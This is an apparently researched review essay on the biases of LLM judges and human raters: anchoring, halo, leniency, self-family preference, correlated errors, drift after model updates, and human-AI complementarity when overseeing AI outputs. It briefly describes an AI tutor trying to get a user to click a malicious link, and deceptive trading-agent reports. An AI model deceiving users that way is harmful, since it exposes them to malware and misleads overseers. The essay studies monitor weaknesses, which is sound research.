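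A high threshold can also make a model's verdicts milder. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked LLMs to rate social media comments for hate speech and compared the models on a scale built from human ratings. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to require more before they called a comment hateful (r = 0.52). A platform that upgraded its model could therefore find less hate speech even if what people post hadn't changed.

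### One impression across every sub-score

A teacher who admires an essay's argument may also give it a generous mark for grammar. Psychologists call this halo, and have documented it in human raters since 1920. Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to do well on everything, so similar sub-scores don't prove it. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the part of each sub-score that the essay's overall quality, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of the skill could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated.

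The LLMs showed less halo than people when Sunkavalli had them give sub-scores for the same English essays as the human raters. The planned comparison had appeared to show the opposite, with a correlation of 0.26 for the LLMs and 0.15 for people, but the LLM figure came from the Brazilian essays and the human figure from the English ones.

| English essay set | Median LLM | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
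| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was added after the first result was known. There is currently no good evidence that LLMs show more halo than trained people. Scoring each skill in a separate request roughly halved the correlation in six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16. This makes the sub-scores more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

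### When the provider updates the model

Organisations that mark with an LLM usually rent the model from a provider, which may replace it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Shift in the average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
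| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts go in both directions, even within one company's series of models, so nobody can predict the next one from the last. A fall of 133 points is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks. If a school changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its writing marks would fall steeply even if the second group wrote just as well.

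In four of the five shifts, agreement with human marks changed along with harshness, although Sunkavalli had expected only harshness to change. The most direct check is to have both versions mark the same essays. Twenty essays would usually reveal four of the five shifts, and the smallest would need about 100. The check requires access to the old version, which the provider may close off, as happened with Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

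Human examiners also differ from their replacements, but an exam board rarely replaces all of them on the same day.

### Favouring related models

An LLM judge can favour models from its own family even without recognising their style. Suppose the judge has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will mark "Sydney" as correct and "Canberra" as wrong. A model from the same family is more likely to make the same mistake, and so to get credit for it.

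In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, using the judge's own answers as the marking key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

The same bias can extend to models from unrelated companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing from options and once in their own words. The study used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled the judge's. The judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong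 from their own knowledge.

Similarity was measured as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where the chance figure allows for how accurate the two models are. Unlike phi, this measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

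Goel and colleagues cite research that found a similar bias in human recruiters, who prefer candidates with skills like their own. Their evidence on machine judges is correlational and is based on openly available models from 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed. But it suggests that using a judge from another company is only a partial remedy.

### Different models, same mistakes

A harsh human examiner affects only the essays they mark, and the biases of many examiners partly cancel out. If one LLM marks every essay, its bias affects all of them and nothing offsets it. Using several LLMs would reduce this problem if their errors were independent.

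Kim and colleagues tested how often models make the same mistakes, using three collections of answers. The first covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the second 71 models on 14,042 questions, and the third 20 models rating how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. In the first collection, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

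Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. But shared verdicts matter whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Any competent judge would presumably have rejected some of those applicants, so the 20% doesn't measure error, but it does show that applying to firms with different LLMs gives an applicant little protection against being rejected everywhere.

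Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their accuracy rises. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase in similarity.

Faulty questions may explain some of the similarity between models' errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on one of the question sets that Goel and colleagues used. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those questions had either a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors, which alone would make those errors look more alike.

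Decision models work differently from ordinary LLMs, so they might make different mistakes. They return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, which makes them much cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, Jev and the Decider, with three LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements from nine sets of human-rated material. They then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 errors in all, and checked how the three LLMs had answered the same items.

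| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

The expected figures are high because they already allow for shared harshness. They reflect how often each LLM gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of the errors, 94.8% of Jev's and 79.8% of the Decider's.

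Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap when they tested eight decision models for bias. The prompts that changed the decision models' verdicts were largely the same ones that affected the 2026 LLM judges (a correlation of 0.95). Shared training is one possible reason. Most decision models are adapted LLMs, and the Decider was trained partly on labels written by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three LLM judges.

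Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. On those items, the machines may have agreed on a defensible answer that most of the raters did not choose.

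## Do machine judges escape fatigue and anchoring?

Machine judges largely avoid fatigue if they judge each case separately, which is one reason people often recommend them. Another is that a program has no reason to defer to an earlier reviewer, but many LLM judges change their verdicts when the prompt contains an earlier score.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Earlier verdicts can easily end up in an LLM judge's input by accident. Suppose a company has a judge score each draft of a text and sends back any draft below the pass mark. The revised draft's file may still contain the old score.

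*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a record. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The texts were of moderate to good quality and covered summaries, code review, creative writing and factual answers. The first version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Each model judged each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four settings for randomness in word choice, for a total of 192,000 calls.

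The texts stayed the same, so the average scores should have too. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the prior score, although for two of them the drop was less than a tenth of a point.

| Model | Change in average score (0 to 5) | Change in share of texts accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
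| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Chance could explain the last two changes in acceptance. Texts that normally scored between 3 and 4.5 also lost 0.23 points on average, so the result is not explained by scores close to 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

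Some of the drop may be sensible, because nobody told the models that the scores were random, and a text that has already failed once is more likely to be weak. But companies usually ask for a second judgement because they want an independent one.

Another test of GPT-4.1 used real data, 441 messages that people had sorted into three categories for a system that checks marketing campaigns. An older program had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these without seeing the old label, but only 25 when the prompt included the label and the record around it, a 48% drop. Even without the label, GPT-4.1 repeated the older program's mistake on 66% of the 222 messages, so the two programs' errors already overlapped heavily. With the label, it repeated the mistake on 82%.

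The researchers put a false label in the prompt for the 219 messages that the older program had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages the model had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the false label on 17, or about 10%.

### A step instead of a slope

People's estimates usually rise with the anchor, but in one test GPT-4.1's scores depended more on whether it was shown a prior score than on the value of that score. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each possible first digit of its score for a piece of creative writing on which the effect was large. Without a prior score, the probability of a 5 was 93%. With one, the first digit was almost always 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Adding a prior score lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.36, and describing the text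 as a revision was enough to lower it to 4.80.

The anchoring index would largely miss this effect, because it compares high anchors with low ones, and here both had similar results. One possible reason is that every prior score was below the pass mark, so 1.0 and 3.9 both meant "rejected". A test with prior scores above 4 could check this.

Even GPT-4.1 does not always show the step. When it rated a summary of a text about relativity, its score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point on the prior score. This is an ordinary anchoring effect, more than twice as strong as the 0.10 among researchers who saw a random access code before rating a paper. Among the Llama models, only the smallest showed a partial step, and the two larger ones hardly reacted to the prior score.

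### Warnings and reasoning aloud

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on the relativity summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse the text criterion by criterion before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores and revision history.

| Instruction | Score without a prior score | Score with one | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
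| Ignore the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither corrective instruction reduced the drop. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the model still scored the text lower when a prior score was present. The drops are slightly misleading, however, because both instructions also raised the score the text received without any history. The anchored score was above the pass mark with the warning, but not with the ordinary prompt.

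The warning worked on the marketing messages. Accuracy was 74.4% with and without the false label, and the model switched to the false label on 4% of the messages it had otherwise judged correctly. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear benefit on these messages. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is simpler, but a team that has to keep them should test a warning on its own task.

Models that reason at length do not seem to be less prone to bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on 30 items designed to reveal human biases, and found the reasoning models no less biased. Most of the models' shifts went in the opposite direction to people's, but anchoring shifted them in the same direction. A model's resistance to anchors may depend more on its confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*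 (2026) cites work in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them.

A machine judge can also see another machine's verdict when its job is to check that verdict. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied three LLM judges that checked programs' decisions about whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one entry might be the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* and the other the whole series. The judges rated from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported each decision. When the researchers reversed the decision shown and changed nothing else, the rating moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, and stronger models' ratings moved more.

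Those shifts alone do not show a bias, since a good judge should lower its rating when a right decision becomes a wrong one. The area under the curve is better evidence because it measures how well the ratings separated right decisions from wrong ones. The judges scored between 0.12 and 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and anything lower means they tended to rate wrong decisions higher than right ones. When the researchers hid the decision and asked only whether the entries matched, the models scored 0.93 to 0.95 on medical terms and up to 1.00 on entries with distinctive names. This task was fairly easy, because the non-matching pairs were mostly random. Still, the result suggests having the judge answer the question itself, then comparing its answer with the decision under review.

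The evidence for anchoring in machines has limits. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only 20 texts. Their 192,000 calls make the results for those texts precise but don't show how well they apply to other texts. The prompt with the prior score also contained an attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole effect. All eight models are now old. Better models may be less prone to anchoring, but there is little sign of this in the study, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest shift and two of the Llama models had almost none.

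The result of an anchoring test may also depend on its design. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined nine models with different instructions, questions and ways of presenting the anchor, producing 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. The paper uses these to illustrate how such choices can lead to different conclusions.

### No working day

Each call to an LLM starts from the same fixed model and the text of the prompt, so if a school sends 500 essays in 500 separate calls, the model treats the last essay the same way as the first. The mammography readers, by contrast, called fewer women back for further tests as a session went on.

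The quality of a rented model could still vary over time if the provider saved computation when its servers were busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no overall decline, but they did report daily and weekly rhythms that accounted for about 20% of the variation in average scores. They suggested that server load might be the cause.

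Their data are weak evidence for a rhythm. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten answers would vary by luck alone with a variance of

0.26² / 10 ≈ 0.0068

The figures in the paper imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so there is almost no variation for a rhythm to explain. The researchers also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. They found six positive results, when about four would be expected by chance.

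Providers can make mistakes, though. Anthropic states in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day, but that three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. A school that used Claude to mark essays in those weeks could have received worse marking without knowing it. Re-marking a few old essays at regular intervals, and after each model update, would help to catch such problems.

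### Many cases in one conversation

Judging each case in a separate call costs more because the program must resend the instructions every time, so some teams put many cases through one conversation. The program then sends the model all the earlier cases and verdicts with each new case, and this history can influence the next verdict.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models 63 yes-or-no cases, such as whether some code was ready for use or whether a comment was appropriate for a forum. The models judged each case alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 other cases with verdicts already filled in. In 15.3% of comparisons, the majority verdict from ten repeats changed when the case had a history. The rate was 29% for code and 6% for whether meals were healthy. Chance caused some of these changes, but probably not most, since repeated verdicts on a case without a history agreed about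 97% of the time.

Temkit describes the shift as one towards "no", but the paper's formula, probability measurements and examples all show the opposite.

| Earlier verdicts | Change in the share of "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11 |
| Half and half | +10 |
| 90% "yes" | +5 |

On average, the models were more lenient when they had already judged other items. For example, a small OpenAI model was given a forum comment that called an idea the dumbest ever. It rejected the comment in all ten trials when the comment appeared alone, but accepted it every time after ten mostly negative verdicts on other comments. The models also gave a "yes" more often after a run of "no" than after a run of "yes", as the asylum judges, loan officers and umpires did.

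Unlike fatigue, the shift did not grow with the length of the history. Five earlier cases had as much effect as 50. The shift was roughly twice as large on cases where the model had wavered when judging them alone. Most of it came from the earlier judgements rather than the extra text. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts on code with 50 general-knowledge questions, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in one small model and from 45 to 18 in another.

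Those histories were ready-made, but in a follow-up three models judged 21 cases in a single conversation, so the history consisted of their own verdicts. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fifteenth case. Even a judge with no memory would have said "no" more and more often, because the cases ran from seven clear positives through seven ambiguous ones to seven clear negatives, which began at the fifteenth case. Temkit suggests that the models' verdicts were reinforcing themselves, but overall the verdicts in this order did not differ significantly from verdicts on the same cases judged alone. When Temkit mixed the positive and negative cases, the share of "no" verdicts showed no significant trend.

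Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, found a similar influence in marking. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 student reports separately, then in one running conversation in alphabetical order, then in another in reverse order. Both conversations shifted the grades significantly and changed the students' ranking more than repeating the separate grading did.

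It is less certain that the separate grades were better. Of the 12 reports that teaching assistants had graded lowest, Grok placed 5 in its own lowest fifth when it marked reports separately, and 4 and 3 in the two conversations. In its lowest two-fifths, separate grading did no better than the conversation in reverse order.

Asking a model several questions about one case in a single call can also make its judgements worse. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging several criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges became more permissive, while the larger one changed much less. Scoring each skill separately reduced the halo effect in essay marking, so the extra calls may be worth the money.

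### Long documents and long jobs

Machine judges can become less reliable when a single case is long. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 LLMs became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Strong judges seem to have improved since then. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two answers about texts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 to 48,000 words). GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Kev-4B, a small decision model, fell from 78% on the shortest texts to 44% on the longest, which is no better than chance. However, the 44% is based on only nine texts, because the rest of the longest ones were too long for it to score.

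The effect of length also varies by task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured how accurately four strong judges assessed answers of different lengths. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer on three of the data sets. On another it was highest for fairly short answers, and on a fifth some judges did better with longer ones.

Models come closest to fatigue when they work as agents, carrying out long jobs in which each step depends on earlier ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the odds of success fell by about a third each time the number of steps doubled, and by half when the researchers shortened the history to save space. The number of steps explained the decline better than the amount of text did. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong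 answers long before they ran out of room for text. A judge that investigates a case over many steps may have the same problem, but one that only reads an essay and returns a mark should not.

### Generous ratings

Managers rarely give their staff the lowest ratings. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini for the same leniency, using three tasks with progressively clearer standards.

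The first task was to rate the chief executives of about 500 large American companies, with almost no guidance on what good performance meant. The model was told to give the lowest rating to the worst 20%, but it gave that rating to only one person, or 0.2%. Rating five executives at a time raised the share only to 0.8%. No managers rated the same executives, so the comparison with people relies on the typical pattern of ratings inside firms. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that the model learned its leniency from human writing, which tends to be polite about people's performance.

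For the second task, the researchers had a model write job applications at five levels of quality. GPT-5-mini was again too generous when it rated them one at a time with labels such as "meets expectations". Rating five together reduced the average error by about 0.24 points on the five-point scale. The drawback of separate calls is therefore that the judge has nothing to compare a case with. Rating small groups, each in a fresh call, might be a compromise, although Temkit's results suggest that even five earlier verdicts can influence later ones when the cases come one after another.

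The third task had a right answer. Online workers had typed out words from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each rater saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers (42.5%), and estimated the worker's overall score. A very good page is often partly luck, so the best estimate lies between that page and the average. The model's ratings closely followed the line

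rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

For a worker who got 80% of the page right, the model's rating was about 62, which is close to the best estimate possible from the information.

The human raters, who were also recruited online, were much less accurate than the model. The model's average error was 8.9 points smaller than theirs when the rating had no consequences, and 12.6 points smaller when it determined the worker's bonus. People's ratings were 9.7 points higher when a bonus was at stake, while the model's did not change. Without a bonus, the human ratings were about right on average, but individual raters scored the same result very differently, so most of the model's advantage in that condition came from having less noise.

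Machine judges' leniency also depends on how clear the case is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) classed 78.6% of the judges' errors on ambiguous items as lenient, compared with 29.4% on items where human raters nearly agreed. But the LLMs that marked essays were usually harsher than people, so machine judges are not consistently lenient or harsh.

A sentence or two in the prompt can change the direction of a machine judge's errors. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested LLMs on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with each paper marked by two people. The best set-up was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. But adding a short instruction to be a "strict grader" threw the marks of 14 of 17 openly available models off by at least 8 points, and three stopped grading altogether.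 The cause was two sentences about withholding credit, one of which told the model never to give partial credit. Further training on about 3,900 marked answers nearly removed the problem in five small models.

### Which errors people and machines share

The table sorts errors by kind, but judges who are prone to the same kind of error do not always get the same cases wrong. Two judges who are both prone to anchoring, for example, will make the same mistake on a case only if they see the same anchor.

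| Error | People | Machine judges | Human, machine or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls after long hours | Clear after night shifts, small after ordinary days | No carry-over between separate calls | Human only |
| Ratings rise when someone's pay depends on them | 9.7 points out of 100 | No change in the one model tested | Human only |
| Rare targets go unnoticed | Strong effect | None from rarity itself with a fixed cut-off, but programs can learn the habit from human labels | Mainly human |
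| An irrelevant earlier score shifts the verdict | Yes, even among experts | Yes, in most models tested | Shared |
| Earlier cases affect the next verdict | A few percentage points | Yes, within one conversation | Shared |
| Low ratings are too rare when standards are vague | Common among managers | Yes, for executives and job applicants | Shared |
| One impression colours every sub-score | Yes | Yes, but less on the same essays | Shared |
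| Formatting wins votes | Slightly | Strongly in most judges tested | Shared, stronger in machines |
| All marks shift at once after a replacement | Rare, since examiners seldom all change together | Up to 133 points out of 1,000 | Machine only |
| A sentence in the instructions wrecks the marking | Unlikely, but untested on the same exam | 14 of 17 open models | Probably machine only |

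## How much do human and machine errors overlap on the same items?

To find out how often people and machines get the same cases wrong, researchers have to give both the same items and compare the answers one by one. Shi and colleagues did this on a large scale to see whether people can still add anything to a model's judgement when the task is to check the work of AI systems.

### Nearly four thousand items

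The items came from eight collections. Some were factual, such as questions about a country's customs. Others asked for a judgement about an AI system, such as whether its last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Three people answered each item unaided, and two other groups of three answered it with different kinds of machine help. This gave nine answers per item, or 35,613 in all, from 416 crowd workers who earned about $15 an hour. The main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each question five times and was scored on its most common answer.

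The unaided panels were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Panel wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Perfect choices between the two would therefore have scored 78.0% (the oracle accuracy). If the errors had been independent, both sides would have been wrong on 37.5% of 34.7% of the items, or 13%. The real figure was 22%. The excess of 9 points comes straight out of what people could have contributed:

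human-only share = people's accuracy × machine's error rate − excess shared errors

0.127 = 0.625 × 0.347 − 0.090

Even after this loss, the panels were right on more than a third of the items that Sonnet got wrong. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, was less useful for correcting Sonnet, as the higher correlation between their errors suggests (0.60, compared with 0.41 between panels and models). On the 3,163 held-out test items, Gemini could have corrected Sonnet on 7.9% and the panels could have done so on 12.1%, although Gemini and the panels were almost equally accurate.

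In an earlier study, Xu and colleagues had found less room for people to improve on a model's answers. About 420 crowd workers and GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 items, which included graduate-level science questions, comprehension questions on long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving the user. The researchers dropped 300 items that were too easy for the model, used some of the rest to tune their methods, and tested on the remaining 952. The people and the model were both right on 390 of these, only the model on 266, only the people on 85 (the 8.9% mentioned earlier), and neither on 211.

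These counts give a phi of about 0.28, so the errors overlapped less than in the larger study. The human-only share was still smaller, because the panels were right on only half the items:

0.089 = 0.499 × 0.311 − 0.066

A weak partner has few corrections to offer, however different its mistakes are.

Both studies may overstate how much unaided people and machines err together, because a rater who consults a chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes. Xu and colleagues allowed raters to use AI tools but not to rely on them exclusively, and Shi and colleagues don't know what most of their raters looked up.

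### Who was right where

The overlap varied widely across collections. The table covers the six largest collections in Shi and colleagues' test items. Its last three columns are calculated from the accuracy and oracle scores in the paper.

| Task | Test items | Panel right | Sonnet right | Only panel | Only Sonnet | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 0.42 |
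| Instructions to a household robot | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.56 |
| Which reply a user preferred | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 0.18 |
| Deceptive messages | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 0.41 |
| Facts that need a web search | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 0.33 |
| Reasoning and language puzzles | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% | 0.37 |

Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, found that how much two models' errors overlap also depends heavily on which models are compared and on the task.

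The largest human-only share in the table, 17%, comes from a task on which neither the raters nor Sonnet clearly beat chance. Raters had to say which of two replies the original user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. Random guessing would have been right on half of Sonnet's errors, or 23% of the items, which is more than the panels managed. The panels were right in 42 of their 67 disagreements with Sonnet when the two replies were nearly identical, but Sonnet was right in 75 of 103 when the replies differed more. The panels' advantage on nearly identical replies is only just outside what chance would produce, and the researchers found it by searching through the disagreements.

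The results for the robot instructions are clearer. On instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, the panels correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that the panels accepted. But the panels were stricter with harmless tasks too, refusing 15 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 1 that the panels accepted. The panels were more lenient than Sonnet on reports of trades by an AI agent that had received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive when the panels did not, and the panels did so twice when Sonnet did not. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports that the panels missed.

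When two judges disagree because one is stricter, as with the two readers of scans, choosing between them item by item gains little. The gain comes from knowing which judge suits which task. When the panels and Gemini disagreed about robot tasks, neither was always the stricter judge. The panels were right on 20 unsafe tasks and 13 safe ones, and Gemini was right on 8 unsafe tasks and 14 safe ones, so there was more to gain from choosing item by item.

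The cultural questions listed four possible answers, and judges had to mark each one true or false. Nearly all the questions (1,141 of 1,227) had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, the panels were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23, but when it marked just one, Sonnet was right in 133 and the panels in 20. A team could therefore side with the panel whenever Sonnet marked more than one answer, without needing to know the right answers. This would have corrected 73 more items than it spoiled, a gain of about 6 percentage points. But part of the panels' advantage here may have little to do with culture. Sonnet marked too many answers as true, and a sentence in the prompt about the usual number might fix that without involving people.

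### Help that spread the machine's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short argument for each, in random order and without any indication of its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Neither suggested answers nor smaller questions changed the panels' overall accuracy much. They scored 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions, against 62.5% unaided. But their errors became more like the machine's. On items Sonnet got wrong, panels were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with its suggestions. On items Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On items the model got right, the panels' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with suggested answers and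 11.5 points with smaller questions.

Showing people the machine's suggested answers is a poor choice for a team that wants to catch the machine's errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items that only the humans get right falls from 12.7% to about 7%, and oracle accuracy falls from 78% to about 72%. On detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks, the panels' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

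In one of the insider-trading reports, for example, the trading agent told its manager that it had received tips about a merger and had considered them. The correct answer in the key was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument for each answer, and the argument for "deceptive" was stronger. All three raters who saw the suggestions chose "deceptive", and they were less confident on average than the unaided raters.

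Smaller questions could also lead people to wrong answers when the machine answered correctly. In one case, raters had to name a Danish film director from the gaps between several birth years. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

The comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. Differences in rater ability are unlikely to explain the results, though, because less able raters would have done worse on all items, and these raters did better where the model was right. Some of the loss in accuracy came from a difference in tools. Neither assistant could search the web, whereas the models in the main comparison could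 for the factual and cultural questions. On questions that needed a search, Sonnet's suggestions lowered the panels' accuracy by 26 points, so raters were partly following poor suggestions that an assistant with web search might not have made.

Small differences in procedure can affect results as much as assistance does. In an early version of the data, unaided panels on the search questions had about seven members and assisted panels had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, and the difference in size alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the extra answers.

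Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They gave raters the model's two most likely answers on the 122 test items where its confidence was lowest. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the model got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on items it got wrong. The second rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a fall. Unaided raters answered so few of the items in the second group correctly that their accuracy had little room to drop.

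Splitting the task into smaller questions failed completely on the 17 deception items in that set. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

The result may depend on what the machine shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts in AI outputs relied on the machine more sensibly when they saw its search results and evidence than when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend this approach for further work but did not test it.

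### Why confidence was a poor guide

A team can avoid copying by collecting the human and machine answers separately and choosing between them afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing. The first uses the answer from the more confident side. The second uses the people's answer whenever the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. The third uses both confidence scores to predict how likely each side is to be right. They applied the rules to 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-machine pairing.

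On average, combining the panel and the model was 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two alone, even with whichever combination rule did best on the test items, which nobody could know in advance. This is a strict comparison because the better source is sometimes the panel and sometimes the model. Compared with Sonnet alone over all the test items, the best rule with unaided panels gained 0.9 points, while perfect choices between the two would have gained 12.1.

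Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 percentage points out of a possible 8.9, or about four items in 952. They estimated that their study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The gain was also modest in an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report that the machine alone scored 87.7% in that study, people alone 80.6% and the combination 89.3%.

In the larger study, confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Its area under the curve was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement within the human panels scored 0.64. But a selector also has to predict whether the people are right when the machine is wrong, and items on which a machine has low confidence are often hard for people too.

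The average confidence of GPT-5-mini in each of Xu and colleagues' four groups makes this plain.

| Who was right | Items | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

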